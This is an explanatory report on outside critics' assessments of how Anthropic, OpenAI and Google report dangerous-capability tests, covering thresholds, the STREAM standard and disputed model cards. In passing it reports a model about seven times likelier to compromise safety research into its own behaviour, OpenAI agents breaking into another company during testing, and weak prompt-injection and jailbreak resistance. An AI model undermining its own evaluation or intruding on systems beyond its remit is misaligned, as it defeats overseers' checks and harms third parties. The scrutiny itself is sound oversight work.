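# Outside criticism of how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report dangerous-capability evaluations

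## How developers report dangerous-capability tests, and who criticises the reports

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (through its laboratory Google DeepMind) test their new AI models for abilities that could help someone cause mass harm, and they publish the results. They conclude either that a model lacks the dangerous ability or that it may have the ability and the company has added protections. Several outside researchers argue that the published evidence does not support these conclusions. At least one of the groups introduced below thinks a company's conclusion is badly argued but true.

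A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example through biological weapons, cyberattacks or automated AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes automated AI research because it could speed up progress so much that every other threat arrives quickly.

ProtocolQA, a set of questions from the research organisation FutureHouse, is a typical biology test. Each question describes a laboratory procedure that goes wrong, and the model has to work out what to change. The original is multiple choice. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI rewrote it to require open-ended answers when testing its o3 model, because that made the test harder and more realistic. The questions need not involve weapons to be relevant, because failed experiments are thought to be a large part of what stops an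 untrained person from making one.

In cybersecurity, the standard test is the capture-the-flag challenge. Testers hide a piece of text, the flag, on a deliberately vulnerable computer system, and the model must break in and read it. Larger versions, called ranges, simulate a whole network, and the model must combine several intrusions. OpenAI judged its models not to be dangerous partly because they could not "sufficiently succeed in the professional-level Capture the Flag challenges". Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, quotes this reasoning in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (2025).

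Both tests use stand-in tasks. Repairing a failed protocol stands in for making a pathogen, and finding a planted flag stands in for breaking into a defended bank. Some other methods come closer to measuring the harm. An uplift study measures how much a model improves what a person can do, usually by giving some participants the model and others only ordinary tools such as internet search. Anthropic ran a controlled trial of this kind for its Claude 4 models, on acquiring and planning the use of biological weapons. In red-teaming, people probe the model freely for dangerous help. These methods cost more than a question set, and model reports rely heavily on question sets.

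### Frameworks, model reports and risk reports

A safety framework is a developer's published policy saying which capabilities require which safeguards. Safeguards are measures against misuse or theft of a model, such as classifiers that block harmful answers or security for the model's weights. Weights are the numbers that make up the trained system, so anyone who copies them has the model. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic still describes its framework as voluntary, though laws now cover some of the same subjects. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit California's frontier AI statute and the European Union's code of practice.

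A model report, which the companies call a system card or model card, is the document a developer publishes about a model and its tests. It usually accompanies a release and contains most of the test scores. OpenAI has committed to publishing the scope of its testing, the evaluations for each risk area and "our reasoning for the deployment decision", as quoted by McCaslin and colleagues. That last commitment matters for much of the criticism because it means the company must give an argument as well as numbers. McCaslin and colleagues also observe that model reports often look like scientific preprints, while the teams behind them work to aggressive commercial schedules.

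A risk report is a developer's periodic written argument about how much risk its models pose. Anthropic commits to publishing one every three to six months. Each report covers all the models Anthropic has publicly deployed as of a date no more than 30 days before publication, along with some it uses only internally. For every threat, the company has to estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. The February 2026 report is more than a hundred pages long. Anthropic may redact passages in the public version but has to disclose that it has done so.

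### The thresholds as they stand

OpenAI works from the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025. The framework tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and has two levels. Broadly, High means that a model makes existing routes to severe harm significantly easier, and Critical means that it opens a new route. In May 2026 OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach. By August the company was rewriting it, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). That report followed an incident in which OpenAI's own agents broke into another company during testing. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI placed a model at Critical for the first time, announcing in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached that level in cybersecurity.

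Anthropic's current policy is version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026. Its two weapons thresholds are called CB-1 and CB-2 (for "chemical and biological") in the company's model reports. The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, although Anthropic runs cyber tests and publishes the results. The report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists four such tests in its summary alone.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, whose third version was published in September 2025, sets thresholds called critical capability levels. At these levels, a model without added protections may pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

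| Developer | Threshold | What a model at that level could do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High, biology | Meaningfully help novices create known biological threats |
| OpenAI | Critical, cybersecurity | Given suitable tools and access, discover new security holes in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, with no human directing it step by step |
| Anthropic | CB-1 | Significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and use, known weapons capable of catastrophic damage |
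| Anthropic | CB-2 | Stand in for the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel weapon |
| Anthropic | Automated research | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress |
| Google DeepMind | Critical capability level, biology and chemistry | Give people with limited resources enough help to add substantially to the expected harm from a mass-casualty attack |

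Anthropic revised the wording of its CB-2 threshold in May 2026. The threshold covers weapons that could do damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A model reaches it if a team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes could use the model to take a novel agent from design to release without a world-leading specialist, when the same team would have to recruit one if it had only the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic has a figure like "hundreds" in mind for the number of such specialists. A model could therefore give a skilled team real help and still fall short of CB-2 if the team would still need the specialist.

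Older documents refer to AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, into which Anthropic used to sort its protections. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes these levels as sets of technical and operational measures. A model needed ASL-3 protections once it might help people with basic scientific training work towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic still uses the term ASL for protections already in place, and promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that reach CB-1. It no longer specifies lists of controls in advance for future models.

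All the thresholds in the table describe what people could do with a model, and none of their definitions includes a test score. The developer therefore has to argue how its test results bear on whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet say in much detail beforehand which evaluations will settle that question.

### The argument in every report

Stripped of detail, the argument runs through the same six steps at each of the three companies.

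1. **Threat.** The developer describes a harm and the people who might cause it, such as a biology graduate trying to produce a known pathogen.
2. **Test.** It chooses tasks that stand for some difficult part of that harm. The tasks have to be hard enough. At saturation, models score so high that the test no longer separates weaker from stronger ones.
3. **Elicited score.** It runs the model and records the result. Elicitation means the prompting, tools, attempts and computing budget used to bring out the model's full ability, and the same model can score very differently under good and bad elicitation.
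4. **Comparison.** It sets the score against something that gives it meaning. Often this is a human baseline, the score of people, usually experts, on the same test.
5. **Conclusion about capability.** It decides on which side of the threshold the model falls. A conclusion, drawn from test results, that the model lacks the dangerous capability is a rule-out. A careful report would also contain a falsification condition: a result, stated in advance, that would make the developer abandon its conclusion.
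6. **Decision on safeguards.** It releases the model with ordinary protections, adds stronger ones, or holds the model back.

Suppose a company gives its model one attempt at each task and no internet access, and the model does poorly. The low score would be weak evidence of what a patient attacker with a browser could do with the model, so it would not support ruling out the dangerous capability. The conclusion might still be correct, because the model might have failed even with more attempts and better tools. Showing that it was false would require positive evidence of the ability, such as a high score in a better test. A gap at any of the other steps would also leave the conclusion unsupported without showing that it is false. A report with no visible gap could still be wrong.

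STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues propose, follows nearly the same sequence. Its criteria are whether a report covers the relevance of the threat, the construction and grading of the test, the elicitation, the model's performance, the baseline and the interpretation of the results. It has no separate heading for the decision on safeguards. Its first version applies only to question-set tests in chemistry and biology. STREAM rates only the reporting, so a badly designed test could do well if the report described it fully.

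### Two ways to argue that a model is safe

A developer can argue that its model lacks a dangerous capability, or it can accept that the model has or might have the capability and argue that safeguards contain it. Anthropic did both in May 2025, when it released two models. It concluded that the smaller, Claude Sonnet 4, "remained below the thresholds of concern" for biological weapons, and gave it no special protections. It turned on ASL-3 safeguards for the larger, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic has described this as a precaution, because Opus 4's results had improved so much that the company could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop biological weapons.

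The two arguments need different evidence. An argument from inability depends on steps two to five, and a high score weakens it. An argument from safeguards accepts that the model has the ability, so it can hold whatever the score, but the developer has to show that the protections work against people who try to get round them. For CB-1, Anthropic says a developer should make a strong case that neither using the product nor stealing the weights will make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophe. Anthropic's own measures include classifiers, vetted access for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses, and security controls.

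A company needs much less evidence to say that it cannot rule out a capability than to show that the capability is present, and companies have acted on the weaker finding alone. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal results, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. The firmer finding came more than three weeks later, after further tests.

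As models improve, developers rely more on safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes overlapping layers of protection, so that if one fails, another may prevent the harm or raise an alarm. It also describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff and then to the public. Much of the post concerns what a model might do on its own initiative, which requires testing its behaviour as well as its ability.

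In its risk reports, Anthropic can also argue that a model's benefits justify its risks, or that the model adds little to the danger competitors' models already pose. These arguments may be reasons to release a model, but they don't show that it is safe. Anthropic has committed to acknowledging significant absolute risk even where its own contribution is small.

### The critics and what they could see

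Stein-Perlman used public documents to compare the three companies' conclusions about biology and cybersecurity with their published results. His main finding is that the companies usually don't explain why those results, many of them strong, indicate safety.

STREAM also started from published reports. Its eight authors come from METR, SecureBio, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and Stanford University, apart from one independent researcher. They consulted 23 experts, some of them at AI companies.

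The Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) is part of the Norwegian research institute Simula. A team there led by Michael Riegler compared Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic reports and with reports from OpenAI and Google, also without testing any models. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* finds weaknesses in Anthropic's report and similar limitations in its competitors' reports.

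MCNAIR, an outside group, publishes reviews of this kind on its website. Using only public evidence, it examined Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2. MCNAIR agrees that the model probably falls short, but objects that the finding depends too much on the judgement of a handful of experts.

Readers of public documents can tell that a report omits evidence, but not whether the company has that evidence. Two of the critics have had access to more than the public documents. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped develop several of the biology tests Anthropic uses, has reviewed an Anthropic risk report with access to non-public data. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, has tested Anthropic's models and reviewed the company's reasoning. For METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk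 Report*, Anthropic gave it unpublished material on the February 2026 report. In that section, Anthropic argues that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research is very low. METR (2026) published an original review and an updated version that accounts for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public text. In the updated version, METR still does not think the report adequately supports its conclusion.

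## Reports that came late or not at all

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without publishing anything about how it had tested the model for safety, though it said the model beat its rivals on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". The first test results on whether the model could help with a pathogen or a cyberattack came 34 days later.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

The complaints began within days. The newsletter Transformer called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory and pointed out that, without a report, nobody outside Google could tell whether it had run any safety tests. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) quotes a Google DeepMind spokesperson, who said on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head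 of product, said the report was missing because this was an "experimental" release, meant to gather feedback in a limited way, and that a model card would follow at the production launch. TIME, which reported her explanation, added that Google had already rolled the model out to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) came out on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. It lists tests under the Frontier Safety Framework among Google's evaluations but gives no results from them. Its only safety figures compare the model with the older Gemini 1.5 Pro on measures such as how often it broke content rules and the tone of its refusals. On 28 April Google expanded the card to 17 pages and added the dangerous-capability results, concluding that the model had reached none of the framework's critical capability levels. Another update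 on 9 May covered a newer version of the model. A longer technical report seems to have followed in late June (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, suggested two explanations for the lack of dangerous-capability results in the first card (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Google might not have finished its tests, or it might have finished them and held back the results until the model reached all users. Google's documents don't settle the matter. In the April card, the company wrote that its evaluations "were held prior to release". Those words are missing from the 9 May edition of the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card*, though this may only be an editing change. But in that edition Google also explains that its tests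 of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level.

This confidence rests on how Google schedules its tests. Google sets an alert threshold well below each critical capability level. If a model stays under that threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next round of tests will reach the critical level. It tests again at regular intervals, or sooner after an exceptional jump in ability. According to Google's own results, the assumption held for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reached the alert threshold in cybersecurity but not the critical level. But it is still an assumption about how fast models improve, and nobody outside the company could check it against the new model's scores until 28 April.

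### What Google had promised

Google had made several voluntary pledges to disclose information about its models. At the White House in July 2023, it agreed to publish reports "for all new significant model public releases within scope", covering dangerous-capability tests where it could responsibly disclose them. In October 2023, it accepted a G7 code of conduct that included a similar promise to report on capabilities and limitations. In May 2024, it signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which include public transparency about risk assessments.

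The passages that critics quote from these pledges set no deadline for publication. Google called the charge that it had reneged "inaccurate" and said it would release a full report "once per model family". On a literal reading, it may have been late without breaking its pledges. But the White House pledge ties each report to a public release, and a reader would expect both at the same time.

On 29 August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust" in *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), from the campaign group PauseAI UK to the company's head. The letter now has 63 signatories. The test results had by then been public for four months, so the stronger complaint was about who had done the testing. In Seoul commitment VIII, companies promise to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders take part in assessing their models. Google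 mentioned "third-party external testers" in its expanded card but didn't name them. In April, Nolan and Kahn had asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model, and had received no answer.

In the campaign's background document, *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, PauseAI treats the late report as a breach of the "spirit" of commitment I, under which companies assess risks before deploying a model. It treats Google's silence about government testers as an explicit breach of commitment VIII.

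Google replied that it was honouring its commitments and gave TIME much of the missing information. Its outside testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It had also shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute, but only after the March release. That admission is more damaging than the missing names, because the institute could not have influenced the decision to release it. It is less clear whether Google broke a promise, since Commitment I asks companies to consider external evaluations only "as appropriate".

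### Which releases need a report

In February 2025 OpenAI launched Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds. The company said it had done "rigorous safety testing" but didn't publish the system card until 22 days after the launch, the same delay as for Google's first card. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) report in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that before the card appeared, OpenAI had disclosed a "medium" risk rating for the underlying model, o3, and promised to publish the evaluations later. Until then, readers had no evidence by which to judge the rating. OpenAI also gave Transformer some information about its testing on request.

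OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and said it would not publish a system card for the model. It said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because the company's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini scored higher on many benchmarks. OpenAI did publish a safety report for those two.

This argument has some merit as a claim about ability. If a stronger model falls below a threshold, a weaker one probably does too, provided it is weaker at the dangerous tasks and not just on average. Kahn and Nolan instead compare GPT-4.1 with an earlier model, GPT-4o. OpenAI was advertising GPT-4.1 as the more capable of the two, so GPT-4o's safety results could not show that GPT-4.1 was below the thresholds. GPT-4.1 beat GPT-4o by 21.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, according to VentureBeat.

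The argument is much weaker for safeguards, since a less capable model can be easier to misuse. In the absence of a report, SplxAI, a company that red-teams AI systems, ran its own tests. It found that GPT-4.1 was three times more likely than its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow intentional misuse, according to CyberScoop. In May OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT and launched a public web page of safety scores, including some for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model drop its refusals. GPT-4.1 did well against jailbreaks written by people (0.96) but poorly on an academic jailbreak test (0.23). None of the scores VentureBeat lists from the page measures whether GPT-4.1 could help someone build a weapon or break into a network.

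OpenAI's exemption depends on how capable a model is, and the White House pledge partly supports it, because the pledge covers only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Gemini 2.5 Pro fits that wording by Google's own description, while GPT-4.1 arguably does not. But the wording would also let a company release one model after another just behind the frontier and report on none of them.

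Google based its defence on the stage of the release. The parliamentarians rejected this, arguing that a model is deployed once anyone on the internet can use it, whatever the company calls the release. They asked Google to adopt that definition and commit to a timetable for future reports. Reporting once per model family is also a problem because it is not obvious where one family ends and another begins. In the April card, Google calls Gemini 2.5 Pro "the next iteration in the Gemini 2.0 series" but also refers to a separate 2.5 series. Bankston worried that versions tailored for coding or cybersecurity might not get their own reports, even though tailoring can markedly change a model's behaviour.

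### Models used only inside the company

Even a report published on release day comes after the developer's staff have used the model, often for weeks or months. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced abilities relevant to cyberattacks, available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. Their guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, calls on developers to write a risk report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and to argue in it that this use is safe.

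Anthropic published a risk report on 14 August 2026 that disclosed an internal model, called Model 2, which it has no plans to release. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes Model 2 as somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5, by roughly 1.5 points on Anthropic's own capability index, with wide error bars. Model 2 had not been through the full set of pre-deployment tests. Anthropic had evidently run enough tests to place it on the index, and so small a lead gives some reason to expect results similar to Mythos 5's on the remaining tests. But this inference is weaker than OpenAI's for GPT-4.1, because Model 2 appears to be stronger than Mythos 5 and so could cross a threshold that Mythos 5 did not.

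Unauthorised people can still gain access to a model that is withheld from the public. In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic discovered that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had obtained a key to models outside their assigned work. They could use Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning of it and reported that nobody had taken the model's weights.

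### From promises to legal duties

Governments could not enforce the pledges at issue in the Gemini dispute. Peter Kyle, later the UK's technology secretary, said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests, but by February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans to regulate AI.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, now requires developers to publish a report on a new or substantially modified frontier model before or when they deploy it. The statute defines frontier models by the computing power used in training, so a company can't exempt a model just because another model, its own or a competitor's, scores higher. Companies may still argue about what counts as deployment. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services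 summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. The public does not automatically see those summaries.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet legal duties that began to apply on 2 August 2025. Companies that sign it agree to give the EU's AI Office a safety report by the time they put a model on the market, with a short extension in some cases. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Mondaq reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026).

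According to Maheshwari and colleagues, all three sets of rules require developers to plan for the risks of internal use and to report on their safeguards and any remaining risk. They propose a single format that would satisfy all three. Even under their proposal, developers would share indicators of insider threat mainly with regulators, in confidence.

Google has also changed its practice since the Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute. Google DeepMind says its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (November 2025) contains more information than earlier cards, and it also published a separate report on that model's dangerous-capability tests. The model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced in September 2026, runs to 14 pages and the safety report to 217. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the length but found the report frustrating because it often gave scores with no way to tell what they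 meant, and because Google sometimes switched between older models in its comparisons so that Argon always came out ahead.

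## What the published reports leave out

Even a long report can omit details that readers need to judge its tests. For example, if a company reports that its model scored 60% on a set of biology questions, readers can't interpret that score without knowing how many questions there were, what they were like, how the company prompted the model, and whether the model refused to answer any. STREAM, the reporting standard from McCaslin and colleagues, lists such details so that outsiders can count how many a report includes.

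### What STREAM requires

STREAM grew out of a checklist that one of its authors, Luca Righetti of GovAI, wrote for analysing companies' reports on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests. Three lead authors separately added shortcomings they had noticed in recent model reports, then merged their drafts. After outside experts commented, five people tried a near-final version on two model reports to see whether they reached similar scores, and the team clarified the wording in response. Version 1 has 28 criteria in six groups.

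| Group | Criteria | What a report has to include |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat each test bears on, the scores that would count for or against a dangerous capability, and a sample question with an answer |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number of questions, the answer format, the origin of the answer key, and how people or a model graded the answers |
| Elicitation | 3 | The exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the prompting, tools and computing budget |
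| Performance | 3 | The average or best score, the margin of error and number of runs, and any results under other test conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | How people did on the same test, or else why there is no human comparison and what replaces it |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion and the evidence for it, the results that would have changed it, a forecast of near-term performance, the time staff had to consider the results before release, and any notable disagreements |

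Each criterion has a minimum standard and a stricter one for full credit. For elicitation, a report meets the minimum if it lists the methods: how the company prompted the model, whether it picked the best of several answers, and which tools it provided. Full credit requires much more detail, including time and computing limits and, if possible, sample prompts.

At most 23 of the 28 criteria apply to any one test, because the details a company has to give depend on whether people or a model graded the answers and whether there is a human baseline.

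McCaslin and colleagues count only what appears in the model report. If the academic paper that introduced a test gives expert scores and the company doesn't repeat them, the report gets no credit for them. This is harsh on a company that used a well-documented test, but a reader with a high-scoring report has all the evidence in one place.

### Three reports from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM, a standard they had helped write, to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. To limit the effect of personal judgement, two of them independently compared the report with every criterion for most tests and wrote down their reasons. For lack of time, only one of them did this for Gemini. All three then met to settle disagreements, usually by consensus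 and in a few cases by majority vote. They sent the results to each company's safety team and considered any objections before finishing.

Together, the three reports met 16 of the 23 criteria at least in part, and 8 of those in full, if a criterion counts as met when any report met it for any test. But no company came close to 16 on any single test. OpenAI did best on its open-ended version of ProtocolQA, where it met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria at least in part. On a set of long-form questions about biological risk, it met 8 of 22. Anthropic's highest count for any test was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19.

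Together, the three companies reported more than any one of them did alone, which suggests that much of the missing information would have been easy to provide. All three used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions from SecureBio about problems in laboratory work. Google published confidence intervals for its scores but left out human experts' scores. OpenAI and Anthropic published the experts' scores but left out confidence intervals. Readers need both to judge whether a model really beats the experts.

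The counts are a rough measure. Every criterion has the same weight, so a note on how the company recruited its graders counts as much as a sample question. The counts also leave out uplift studies and red-teaming, which STREAM doesn't yet cover, so Anthropic got no credit for describing its controlled trial on biological weapons. All three reports also predate STREAM. On the other hand, Reed and colleagues chose these companies because their reports were among the most detailed at the time. Some other developers had published too little about their chemical and biological tests to make a comparison worthwhile.

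None of the three reports met any of the remaining seven criteria for any test. The most important things missing were a sample question, a full account of the elicitation, and a statement of what results would disprove the conclusion.

### A test with no sample question

Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 includes a private test called "Bioweapons knowledge questions", which Reed and colleagues attribute to the consultancy Deloitte. Anthropic describes it as 33 questions about biological weapons and "specific steps of the weaponization pathway", but gives no example.

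Reed and colleagues point out that a reader can't tell from the published reports whether the model had to recall facts or to reason and plan. It is also unclear whether the questions were open-ended or precise, and whether a broad summary was enough for a good mark. These details determine what a score means. If the questions only require facts that anyone could look up, a high score is little evidence that the model offers more than a search engine, while a low score would be good evidence that the model is weak in this area. If they require detailed planning, a high score would be alarming, but a low score would be less reassuring than one on factual questions, because the model might still help with easier steps.

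Anthropic did disclose the number of questions, which is useful by itself. If each answer is either right or wrong, one question is worth three percentage points, and a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 17 points either way. Readers can therefore give little weight to a small difference between two models on this test, but it is still unclear what a large difference would mean.

McCaslin and colleagues show how a company could publish a sample question safely. Their invented question asks for a laboratory protocol to enhance a pathogen, and they black out the pathogen, the property to enhance and every step of the answer. A reader can still see that the model has to write a long, multi-part procedure, that it may assume a high-containment laboratory, and that the question is about average in difficulty for the test. OpenAI had already published a redacted question of this kind in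 2024.

### Scores with and without safeguards

A model can do badly on a weapons test because it doesn't know the answers or because it refuses to give them. A refusal offers much less protection than ignorance, since an attacker may find a jailbreak or steal the weights and train the model to stop refusing. Bowen and colleagues, whose work the research organisation FAR.AI published, therefore want companies to report results both without safeguards, to show what the model could do in the worst case, and with them, including under deliberate attack, to show how well the protections work.

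In early 2025 most developers reported test results for a model either with safeguards or without them, but not both. OpenAI had published both for o1. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, without clearly defining the term, and gave no results with safeguards on. Google's model card for Gemini 1.5 covered only the version with safeguards. Meta wrote that it had not detected any meaningful help to malicious actors from Llama 3.1 but gave no scores, and DeepSeek reported no safety tests of R1.

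Bowen and colleagues ran a small experiment to show what either kind of result would miss. They had no access to unprotected models, so they measured knowledge with WMDP-Chem, a set of weapons-related chemistry questions mild enough that models don't refuse them. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

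| Model | Correct answers | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 look equally dangerous if only knowledge is measured, although GPT-4o was far more willing to help. Measuring only compliance would miss that a jailbroken o1 would have given an attacker much more help than Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was about as compliant. The researchers call this a proof of concept, not a safety evaluation. Their questions were only a proxy for real ability, and all four models are now obsolete.

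STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, also says that a report should state which safeguards were active in each test and whether the testers tried to get round them. Ideally, it says, companies would test a model both with and without safeguards, partly because removing them can damage the model. On two chemical and biological tests, o1 scored higher with safeguards than without. A company that tested only the version without safeguards could underestimate what its model can do.

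Anthropic has since turned the distinction into two products. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated 9 June, describes them as configurations of a single new model. Mythos 5 went to vetted partners, and Fable 5 has additional safety classifiers. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 when the classifiers don't trigger, and about as well as an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, when they do.

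Outsiders could not repeat this comparison, because Anthropic did not release Mythos 5 to the public. Even testing Fable 5 was awkward, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. Most outside testers used Anthropic's programming interface, which returned a refusal when a prompt triggered a classifier. They could count the refusal as a failure or pass the question to Opus 4.8, but neither choice measures how well Fable 5 itself could have answered.

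### The report on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

The CAISS team found that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in that system card. According to Simula's summary of the analysis, this is because some headline scores depend on Anthropic's internal testing software, its own evaluation methods, very large amounts of computing power, or model settings that customers can't select. When Simula published the summary, outsiders couldn't run the models at all, because Anthropic had shut both down worldwide to comply with an emergency US export-control directive barring foreign nationals from using them.

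When a score can't be reproduced, readers have to take the company's word for it, though it may still be correct. A large computing budget may even be good practice in a dangerous-capability test, because a well-funded attacker could have one too.

The problem extends beyond Anthropic, as the CAISS team itself says. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models, on benchmarks of every kind. (Michael Riegler of CAISS is one of its many co-authors.) In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing, such as the prompt template or the limit on answer length. Where a developer and an outside group had both published results on the same thing, the outside groups had reported 16.6% of these settings and the developers none. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had published a result.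 Where several organisations had measured the same thing, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold about half the time.

The CAISS team also found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated training data. Contamination means that a model saw test questions or answers during training, so its score overstates its ability. In a dangerous-capability test, this makes the model look more dangerous than it is, so a company that cites a low score to rule out a capability gains nothing by hiding contamination. The missing details matter more for the general benchmarks on which companies compete. The team judged that Anthropic still disclosed more about contamination than OpenAI or Google did, and more about how its models compared with competitors'.

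A more serious charge concerns how Anthropic presented bad news. Simula lists three ways in which Mythos 5 did worse than earlier models:

- In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, it was about seven times more likely to compromise safety research, meaning that it worked against attempts to test and evaluate its own behaviour.
- The model and its safeguards were less effective at blocking prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in the material a model reads.
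- It handled conversations about self-harm less well.

Anthropic's report includes all three, but the CAISS team says it gives them little prominence beneath a reassuring headline. The team calls this the clearest sign that Anthropic presented the model as better than the evidence shows.

The self-harm finding is a fair test of this complaint. In the opening summary, Anthropic writes that the two models "perform similarly to our previous models" on prompts about user wellbeing and several other subjects. Two sentences later, it reports "some regressions" in discussions of suicide and self-harm and says that updating the instructions for its claude.ai app largely fixed them. The reassurance comes first, but someone who read only the summary would still learn of the decline. The description of the fix is easier to fault, because instructions written for one app would not protect people who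 reach the model through other companies' products.

Self-harm is also quite different from mass harm. The finding on safety research is more relevant to dangerous-capability reports, because companies use models to help test other models. But a sevenfold increase doesn't show how common the behaviour is. An increase from 0.1% to 0.7% of attempts and one from 10% to 70% would call for different responses.

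The last item specific to Anthropic was a background safeguard that lowered the model's performance on advanced tasks without explicitly telling the user. This is a problem for outside testers as well as customers. A tester who doesn't know about the safeguard could mistake a deliberate reduction for a lack of ability, and might report that the model is harmless in the area where the company thought it needed restraining. The safeguard appears to be one meant to stop people using the model to develop other advanced language models. Anthropic changed it quickly, and noted in a changelog added on 11 June that the first edition of the card had described only its initial version.

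In August 2026 CAISS published a wider review of AI in Norway. According to Simula's *State of AI in Norway*, the centre concluded that nobody should treat system cards as independent safety assurance, and that organisations with high-risk uses need their own tests. That is sound advice for a hospital choosing a chatbot, but it helps less with biological weapons, where few organisations have the expertise to run the tests.

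### Newer reports from OpenAI and Google

Reed and colleagues scored 2025 reports against STREAM and urged others to do the same, but nobody appears to have scored a 2026 report this way. Outside reviews of OpenAI's and Google's newer reports are more piecemeal.

The CAISS team found declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 comparable to those in Anthropic's card, and it regards them as a pattern across the industry. *Silent Updates* (2026) counts GPT-5, which has a forty-page system card from 2025, among the most thoroughly documented systems in its sample. But the card refers to the tested models only by general names such as "gpt-5-thinking", while OpenAI offers customers dated versions. An outside auditor can't tell which dated version produced the published safety scores, or whether it is the one now in use. STREAM requires reports to give the exact version for this reason.

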